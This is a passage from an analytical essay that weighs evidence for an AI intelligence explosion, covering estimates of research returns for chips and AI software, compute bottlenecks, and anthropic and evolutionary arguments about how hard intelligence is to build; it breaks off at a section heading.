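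Yudkowsky appealed instead to the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticised forecasts based on the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The trade-off had held while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off broke down. Lucas concluded that a surface trend may not survive a change in its causes, so forecasters should model the causes. Moore's law is also a surface trend, and researchers who think faster would change its causes.

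Yudkowsky also objected that people who take the outside view cannot agree on which cases are similar. Kurzweil used the recent history of chips, and Hanson used farming and industry. One online commenter classed the idea of an intelligence explosion with "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never come true. Each choice gives a different forecast, and Yudkowsky saw no way to argue about which is right. He thought the outside view should work well only when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble one another. He also did not think four transitions could support a figure as precise as Hanson's doubling time.

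Hanson replied that new abstractions are far too easy to invent. Anyone can propose a hidden "difficulty curve" for chips, and somebody else can propose another that gives the opposite result. He would trust such a concept only after it had proved useful on familiar problems, where people can check it. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

The Lucas critique succeeds against Kurzweil's chart because the chart assumes the same curve will continue after the cause of progress changes. But the critique doesn't provide the replacement curve that a forecast of explosive growth needs. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Salamon and Bostrom estimate that humanity once needed about a million years to add enough output to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and it now takes 90 minutes. They draw the suitably modest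 conclusion that today's pace does not guarantee the future pace, not that AI will speed growth up again.

The difficulty curve can also be tested, as Hanson demands, because we can estimate r from past progress and research effort without knowing anything about superintelligence.

### Factories, experiments and equipment

Faster thinking would not speed up the physical parts of chipmaking, such as heating a furnace. Chipmakers need years to build factories, and they have to test each new process by sending wafers through a long series of physical steps. Yudkowsky's 2008 version avoids this problem by assuming that robots and sensors improve as quickly as chips do. Without that assumption, he said, the equation should use the slower progress of sensors and robots instead of that of chips.

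Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months. Part of that time is physical work, which takes the same time in every doubling, and the rest is thinking, which takes half as long after each doubling.

| Physical work per doubling | Doubling time approaches | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.8 months | 1.8 months | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
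| 6 months | 6 months | 7.0 years | 12 years |
| 9 months | 9 months | 9.0 years | 16.5 years |
| 18 months | 18 months | 15 years | 30 years |

If physical work takes up a third of the time, progress can never be more than three times as fast as it is now. That would still be a large change, since 20 doublings would take 12 years instead of 30, but growth would settle into an ordinary exponential.

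The physical work might get faster too. If it started at six months and shrank by a fifth with each doubling, all the doublings would again fit into a finite period of 54 months. Fast thinkers might also work through several generations of designs while one factory was under construction, then build only the last. How many generations they could skip would depend on how far they could trust untested designs.

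Yudkowsky offers a rough test for whether a field is limited by thinking or by equipment. Most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers are the bottleneck. Telescopes and particle accelerators run on tight schedules around the clock, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Chip factories also run day and night because their equipment is so expensive. By this test, thinking may be the bottleneck in chip design, but equipment seems to be the bottleneck in manufacturing.

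He expects a rational system to invest in whatever is holding it back, so it would spend heavily on improving slow equipment. But he grants that building better equipment takes longer than writing better software, and he compares the wait to the delayed neutrons that slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. He suggested that a superintelligence might bypass large factories by working out how proteins fold, then using custom-made proteins to build molecular machines. AI systems have since become good at predicting protein structures, but nobody has built such machines, so this remains speculation.

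### Why Yudkowsky gives chips little weight

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much part in an intelligence explosion. He kept the argument because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. But he considered speed the less interesting improvement, noting that the dominant species on the planet does not have the fastest neurons.

Yudkowsky also thinks that waiting for new chips would be a poor investment, because an AI system could reinvest the gains from better code or rented computers almost at once. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded hourly for a year, the second returns about 6,300-fold. The comparison assumes that the small gains keep coming, and he accepts that improvements to code would eventually reach a ceiling. He expects a system to turn to new chip factories only if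 the quicker methods run out before it finds a way to do without such factories.

His evidence that algorithms matter more comes partly from computer chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had an Elo rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion FLOP/s. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor at 2.4 billion FLOP/s. It would have been roughly an 18-to-1 favourite against Deep Blue despite having about a fifth of the computing power. But this comparison overstates the software's advantage, because Deep Blue did most of its searching on special-purpose chess chips that the FLOP/s figure leaves out.

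## How much research effort each improvement has cost

Whether machine researchers could make chips improve ever faster depends on how quickly chips have been getting harder to improve. We can't infer this from the steady pace of Moore's law alone, because research effort was growing at the same time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tried to measure that growth. People draw opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion from their figures.

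### The record for chips

Bloom and colleagues compare a technology's growth rate with the amount of research behind it. To measure the research, they divide research spending by researchers' wages, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could have hired (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, in the survey *Estimating Idea Production*).

Under Moore's law, chip density doubles every two years, which is growth of 35% a year if compounded continuously, or 41% if compounded once a year. *Against the singularity hypothesis* reports the finding that research productivity in chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the pace of improvement stayed about the same, research effort must have risen about 18-fold.

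Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or 6.7% a year. When effort and technology both grow exponentially, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips, r is about 5, since density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times. On these figures, Yudkowsky was right to reject Kurzweil's suggestion that the difficulty of improving chips might rise as fast as chips got better.

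### Two readings of the same numbers

Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The difficulty comes from the problems that remain, so having machines do the research would not remove it. He adds that even a slow decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

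An intelligence explosion depends on whether research effort grows faster than difficulty. To keep chip density doubling every two years, each doubling needed about 14% more research effort than the one before. If the researchers were software running on those chips, each doubling would also double the research effort available. After 20 doublings, the next one would need about 15 times the original effort, but the research force would be a million times as large. Research productivity did fall, as Thorstad says, but far too slowly to stop this feedback.

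The same figures can be applied to Yudkowsky's 36-month sum, in which chips never get harder to improve. If λ is 1, an r of 5 means that β is 0.2. Each doubling then takes 57% as long as the last, and the total rises to only 42 months. The total is much more sensitive to λ, which measures how well extra researchers can work in parallel. The table keeps r at 5 and the first doubling at 18 months.

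| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 57% as long | 42 months |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 66% as long | 53 months |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 76% as long | 74 months |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 87% as long | 139 months |

Starting from the two-year doubling in the chip data would make every total a third longer.

A low λ is more realistic. Bloom and colleagues measured density, and now that clock speeds have stalled, doubling density would mostly supply twice as many machine researchers rather than researchers who think twice as fast. Larger teams duplicate more work. The calculation also leaves out the factories and test wafers that slow chipmaking, and it assumes that r stays at 5 through doublings that no chip has yet achieved.

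### How far the chip estimate can be trusted

r can vary greatly depending on which researchers are counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that a new field's own workforce often grows much faster than the wider group of researchers whose ideas it uses. Suppose a technology improves tenfold while its specialists increase from 2 to 20 and the wider group from 1,000 to 1,500. Counting only the specialists gives an r of 1, while counting the wider group gives 5.7. Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem and dropped several technologies, including lighting, because they could not work out which research had contributed.

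For chips, the count of research effort would have to be very wrong to bring r down to 1. Density rose about 3-million-fold over the period, so research effort would have had to rise by the same factor. If effort actually rose 324-fold, the square of the reported increase, r would still be 2.6.

A more basic doubt is whether the measured effort caused the progress, since dividing one growth rate by another gives a number even when the two are unrelated. Erdil and colleagues tested this on Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole US economy, which measure technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Erdil and colleagues' statistical fit gave about 0.25.

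The fit could not rule out that research effort had no effect. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, 6 of the fits implied that more research slows progress. The estimates are this uncertain because effort and productivity rose together so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data are about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other industries that Bloom and colleagues studied. They also cite Guzey and colleagues (2021), who argue that the finding for Moore's law changes under other reasonable measures of effort.

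If both central estimates are right, r is about 20 times higher for chips than for the economy as a whole. With an r of 0.25, a feedback loop would slow down from the start. A value measured for chips is therefore weak evidence about AI software, which needs its own estimate.

### Returns to software research

Software matters more than hardware for a fast intelligence explosion because improving it requires no new factories. Software progress can also, in principle, be measured by how much less computing a new program needs to match an old one. Training a language model to match GPT-2 took 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

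Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to the chess program Stockfish and several other kinds of software. Stockfish improved gradually from 2013 to 2024, except for a sudden jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Jumps like this make r harder to estimate, because a single idea can account for much of the progress in a short record. Whitfill and Wu describe the survey's evidence as imperfect and mixed, and say that r could be above 1.

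Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, which come from Ho and Whitfill's (2025) study of three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. They describe the uncertainty as substantial.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues, together with Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for the finding that past software progress would not have accelerated on its own with a constant amount of research. This only means that β is above zero, which is also true of chips, where r is about 5. The finding is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because it leaves open what would happen once better software also increased the amount of research.

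Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r for AI software is about 1. They use a figure from earlier work for the efficiency of training algorithms, which triples every year, and assume that research effort, including staff and computing, also triples. Their estimate is only as reliable as those two numbers, and published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

They then drop the simple loop's assumption that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In their model, efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add more research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress accelerates only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

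Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the record using a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. AI systems had gained 16 points since February 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. On this estimate, each doubling of efficiency has added a little under 50% to research effort, about half of what acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

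The next table repeats the calculation for each published estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, keeping their other numbers the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
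| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

The past 9% would have been enough only with the tenfold estimate. The conclusion that AI is below the threshold therefore depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right, and on a survey answer that its users distrust.

Another estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the threshold of 15% per index point is still some way off. They estimate that one point improves AI systems that do research by as much as running roughly 15–30% more of them would. If these systems do only part of the research, the effect on total research effort is proportionally smaller. Even at 30%, they would need to account for at least half of all research spending to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the systems' share is still low. That may change soon, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share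 of its research computing spent on running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The 15–30% estimate is based on studies from 2023 and earlier.

### Why people and computers are hard to tell apart

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI developers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. These rates are close to the threefold growth in efficiency.

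Suppose staff, computing for experiments and efficiency all triple every year. The record would look the same whether the extra researchers caused all the progress, the extra computing caused all of it, or each caused half. Total research effort triples in every case, so r for the two inputs together is 1. But an explosion through software alone would multiply researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, so the relevant r is the one for researchers alone. That would be 1, 0 or 0.5 in the three cases, and more data of this kind could not distinguish them.

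Separating the effects of staff and computing requires cases in which one grew without the other. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams random amounts of each and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both.

### How a compute bottleneck would work

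Even if researchers contribute a lot today, adding more may help less and less if the computing for experiments stays fixed. The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for combining computing for experiments, K, with research labour, L:

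research effort = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant γ (gamma) sets the weight of computing in research effort. The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows, with γ at 0.5 and computing fixed.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 30 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
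| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers achieve only twice as much, because they spend their time waiting for experiments. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a limit to what adding researchers can achieve, and it eventually stops an explosion unless ideas get easier to find. But at 0.9 the limit is so high that a large acceleration could come first. Whether σ is above or below 1 therefore matters much more for whether growth can continue forever than for the first few years.

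If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. r would then have to exceed 3, which is higher than every estimate for AI software given so far. For chips, an r of 5 would be enough as long as labour's share was more than a fifth.

### What the estimates of substitution show

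*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reports the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers and computing prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. They tested whether the companies used more computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

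The first model gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, researchers could easily replace computing, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion. The second model, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading AI systems, gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

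Both models use the fact that companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The first model measures the price of computing per operation, which fell sharply relative to the cost of labour. Companies that spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace other things, so this model implies that computing easily substitutes for labour. The second model measures the price per experiment at the scale of the largest models, which rose relative to the cost of labour because those models grew so quickly. If companies spend a larger share on something even as its price rises, they must find it hard to do without, so this model implies almost no substitution. Which model is right depends on whether AI research needs experiments near the size of the largest models, and the spending data don't show whether it does.

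The result that favours an explosion is also less stable than the paper suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe all their alternative tests as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated computing prices in another way, the first model's σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Neither figure is clearly different from 1. The second model's σ stayed near or below zero in these tests.

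It has a serious weakness of its own, though. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training. This holds the number of full-size experiments constant for all ten years, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The estimates of σ would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong but the true one were constant, but changes in the ratio over time could make them invalid. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

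Small experiments could ease the bottleneck if their results carry over to large models. A company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of full size can do a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, though some methods that work at small scale may fail at a larger one. Shrinking experiments by a fixed factor only postpones the bottleneck, and AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs to remove it.

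Training may be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that pattern continues, companies will get the full benefit of better algorithms only if they also keep increasing their training compute. Historical estimates of r would then be too optimistic for a world with a fixed number of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves both kinds of compute bottleneck out of its model, so the real conditions for an explosion may be harder to meet than the ones it gives.

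### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth in the past has usually levelled off. His example is a 1960 model of world population that fitted past data well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population growth slowed, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion. He finds the evidence for sustained acceleration in AI much too weak. He notes that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example does not show that intelligence produces design ability.

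This objection works well against predictions of unlimited growth, but less well against predictions of a thousandfold improvement that then levels off. Thorstad softened his description of the growth assumptions from "implausible" in the 2022 working paper of *Against the singularity hypothesis* to "undersupported" in the published version. "Undersupported" fits the evidence better, because estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

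He argues that bottlenecks limit all research, just as physical work limits chipmaking. If nine tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect something similar in AI research, where machines may speed up the parts that are easy to check and produce a temporary spurt. Some of those parts also have little room to improve. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no research can make it more than twice as fast.

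The usual reply is that the slow part can shrink too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes each improvement in technology as shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automation that spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They admit that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest. The reply therefore shows that Thorstad is wrong to treat a single bottleneck as decisive, but it doesn't show that AI developers will overcome the bottlenecks they face.

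Thorstad also raises physical limits, which restrict how far chips can improve more than how soon they get there. In the 42-month calculation, chips would complete all 15 doublings that atomic size could allow in a flat layer before growth had to stop.

His remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

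Each doubling of computing also adds about the same number of points to the Epoch index. But a linear gain does not show how useful each point is for research. If every 4.5 points doubled research effort, that effort would grow exponentially while the index rose linearly. Thorstad's argument also assumes that an explosion must come from greater intelligence, whereas Ord's labour explosion needs only more AI researchers. But this reply does not defend the claim about intelligence that Thorstad set out to criticise, and a shortage of computing for experiments would limit growth from a larger workforce most.

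## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about its difficulty

Natural selection cannot plan ahead, yet it has produced human-level intelligence. This is the oldest evidence about whether machines will ever be able to do research. Estimates of r describe only how fast research might accelerate once they can.

### The argument and its weak premise

In 1976 Moravec used the existence of natural intelligence to argue that engineers could build human-level AI, and he thought they should have "great confidence" of doing so "in short order". He compared intelligence with flight, since birds, bats and insects had proved that things heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. Chalmers reasons in the same way, assuming that evolution worked mechanically, without miracles.

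Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

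Biology firmly supports premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant premise 4. The weak point is premise 2, the inference that if something happened once, it was not hard to achieve.

"How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" contrasts two hypotheses to make "hard" precise. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops human-level intelligence.

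Engineers might also copy evolution by simulating it on fast computers. This plan relies on premise 2 as well, and on having enough computing power to repeat evolution's search. If Hard Intelligence were true, they would have to simulate evolution on enormous numbers of planets before one produced intelligence.

### Why our own existence is poor evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily, because only planets where intelligence evolved contain anyone to study them. This undermines the common-sense reasoning behind Premise 2, that something that happened on the only planet we have studied closely presumably isn't astronomically rare. If Hard Intelligence is true but the universe is large enough, intelligence still evolves on a few planets. If intelligence is easy, it evolves on far more. In both cases, every civilisation finds that evolution produced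 it, so this observation doesn't favour either hypothesis. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with animal sonar. People could have evolved whether or not any animal had sonar, so we would not expect to find sonar on Earth if it were extremely hard to evolve. Its presence is therefore good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Human intelligence differs because without it we would not be here to ask how hard it was to evolve. An engineer who overlooked this difference might conclude that AI is about as difficult to build as sonar.

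The same bias can hide luck at every earlier stage, because if intelligence requires luck, every intelligent species will find it in its own past. *Observer selection effects*, a text from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, lists possible examples, including a moon that stabilises the planet, a giant neighbour that deflects comets, and a very unlikely chemical accident that produced cells.

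### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

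Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers in your reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. After heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms is therefore 100 times as likely after heads, and the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 100/101.

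Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

| Rule | Probability of heads before learning the room number | After learning that it is 1–10 |
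|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

If SSA's reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because under either hypothesis every such being comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. If biologists then found evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10⁹⁷⁶ to one against it.

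SSA is neutral between the two hypotheses only if the universe is large enough for somebody to exist under both. In a universe with 10²⁴ living planets, the chance of at least one civilisation under Hard Intelligence would be 1 in 10⁹⁷⁶, so anyone's existence would refute it. The figure of one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore matters only if the universe is infinite or unimaginably large, as some cosmological theories imply. A success rate of one planet in 10²⁰ would avoid this problem and still make copying evolution hopeless.

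### Objections to both rules

SSA leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, identifies it as the premise behind the Doomsday argument, which claims that people have systematically underestimated the risk of early human extinction. The argument works like God's Coin Toss. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you know that you are among the first 200 billion. Under SSA, being among them is 1,000 times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so you should strongly expect humanity to end fairly soon. It seems wrong that anyone could learn so much about the future by counting the people born before them. In his doctoral thesis, Bostrom (2000) found that SSA has even stranger consequences and proposed a modified version to avoid them.

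SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class in God's Coin Toss includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

SIA avoids the Doomsday argument, because the extra weight it gives to the larger population cancels the shift towards the smaller one. But it has the equally strange consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. SIA's support for easy evolution has a similar fault, because hardly any discovery about fossils or brains could change it. Shulman and Bostrom describe the grounds for this support as almost a priori, or barely dependent on observation.

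SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved early, few civilisations would be on a planet as old as Earth, which is 4.5 billion years old. If it were common nearby, aliens might have settled Earth before humans appeared. SIA also raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, because simulated observers could vastly outnumber all others. After allowing for these effects, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SIA intelligence could still be several orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not nearly as rare as Hard Intelligence implies.

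Anyone who accepts SIA can therefore grant premise 2 with little further study of biology. Everyone else needs evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom look for it in abilities that evolved outside the human line and the dates of the main events in evolution.

### Intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants

The existence of a civilisation guarantees that intelligence and everything it depends on evolved once, among that civilisation's ancestors, but not that similar abilities evolved in other animals. When separate lineages develop the same ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, the selection effect cannot explain the extra cases.

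The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

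These cases are strong evidence against some versions of Hard Intelligence. Suppose the path from a simple worm to the abilities of a crow were so difficult that the chance of any lineage outside our own completing it was one in a million. Almost every civilisation would then find no clever animals except its own relatives. Finding even one independent case would be about a million times less likely than if the path were easy, so the discovery should reduce the odds of this hypothesis by the same factor. Each version we rule out this way makes it less likely that intelligence was hard to evolve at all.

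Shared ancestry limits this reasoning to what evolved after the lineages split. Octopuses, crows, elephants and humans all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. If neurons required extraordinary luck, all four lineages benefited from the same luck. Some less obvious feature of that ancestor could also have made later intelligence possible.

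Eyes illustrate the problem. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Yet all animals with eyes inherited light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the genes that control eye development, from a common ancestor. The 40 cases show that eyes evolve easily in animals that already have these proteins and genes, but not how hard it was to evolve the proteins and genes themselves.

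Similar behaviour may also come from very different brains. A crow's brain might work in a way that cannot extend to human-level intelligence, just as the chess programs of 2012 beat every human player but were of little use for anything else. No other living species has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may stop others from following.

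Shulman thinks this evidence leaves three main possibilities. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor. Evolving the intelligence of crows and octopuses may be easy, but going further may be very hard. Or the common ancestor may, by great luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

### Carter's argument from timing

Earth's oceans formed as early as 4.4 billion years ago. The Sun will become bright enough to evaporate them in about 1.1 billion years. Human intelligence therefore appeared about 80% of the way through the time available for it to evolve.

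In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is evidence that intelligent life is rare. Biology determines how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and the physics of the Sun determines how long Earth stays habitable. Carter saw no connection between the two, so they could easily have differed by many orders of magnitude. If intelligence typically took only 100 million years to evolve, most civilisations would arise on much younger planets than ours. If it typically took trillions of years, most planets would never produce it. On the rare planets that did, it would have to evolve while the planet was still habitable, and would often appear late in that period. This matches our situation, so Carter favoured the explanation that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable.

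The argument gives people who use SSA a reason to lean towards Hard Intelligence. It depends on the assumption that nothing else delayed our evolution, which geologists have since disputed. But Carter's reasoning also led to a mathematical model that rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

### Why hard steps look alike afterwards

Carter supposed that our ancestors passed through a small number of hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), describes such a step as against the odds in the time allowed. The model ignores easier steps because they take comparatively little time.

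Robin Hanson explained the model's main result with an example about locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone who tries will fail, but you hear only about the successes. In one such success, the times from shortest to longest are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three each took between 15 and 19 minutes, and their times don't show which was which. Even a lock that took a million years on average would look the same, because anyone who opened it within the hour must have been very quick.

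The mathematics behind this is short. If a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time, its chance of happening within a time t is about λt. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of completing them all is about

λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λₙ · tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that complete every step within their habitable time T. The share of them that finish by an earlier time t is the ratio of two such expressions. All the λs cancel, leaving

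share finished by time t = (t / T)ⁿ

The timing of human intelligence's evolution is therefore evidence about how many hard steps it required, but not about how hard they were. If it required seven, Hanson's calculation implies that only about 21% of the planets that produced human intelligence, or (4.4 / 5.5)⁷, would have done so as early as Earth did.

The average time left after the last hard step is T / (n + 1), which is also the average gap between consecutive hard steps. The table applies both formulas to Earth, which has about 1.1 billion years left.

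| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Average time left (billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.00000002% | 0.05 |

Four steps fit best, but the data allow a wide range. Carter proposed one or two, because he thought Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years in all. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports later estimates of four steps and of five or six, and one analysis in which up to 12 steps remained plausible.

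These results rule out the idea that our ancestors needed luck at hundreds of separate points. If they had, we would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable time. Ordinary evolution must have been enough to produce most of what happened, apart from a few hard steps. This only partly supports premise 2, because a single step could still be hard enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

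### Hard steps since the split from chimpanzees

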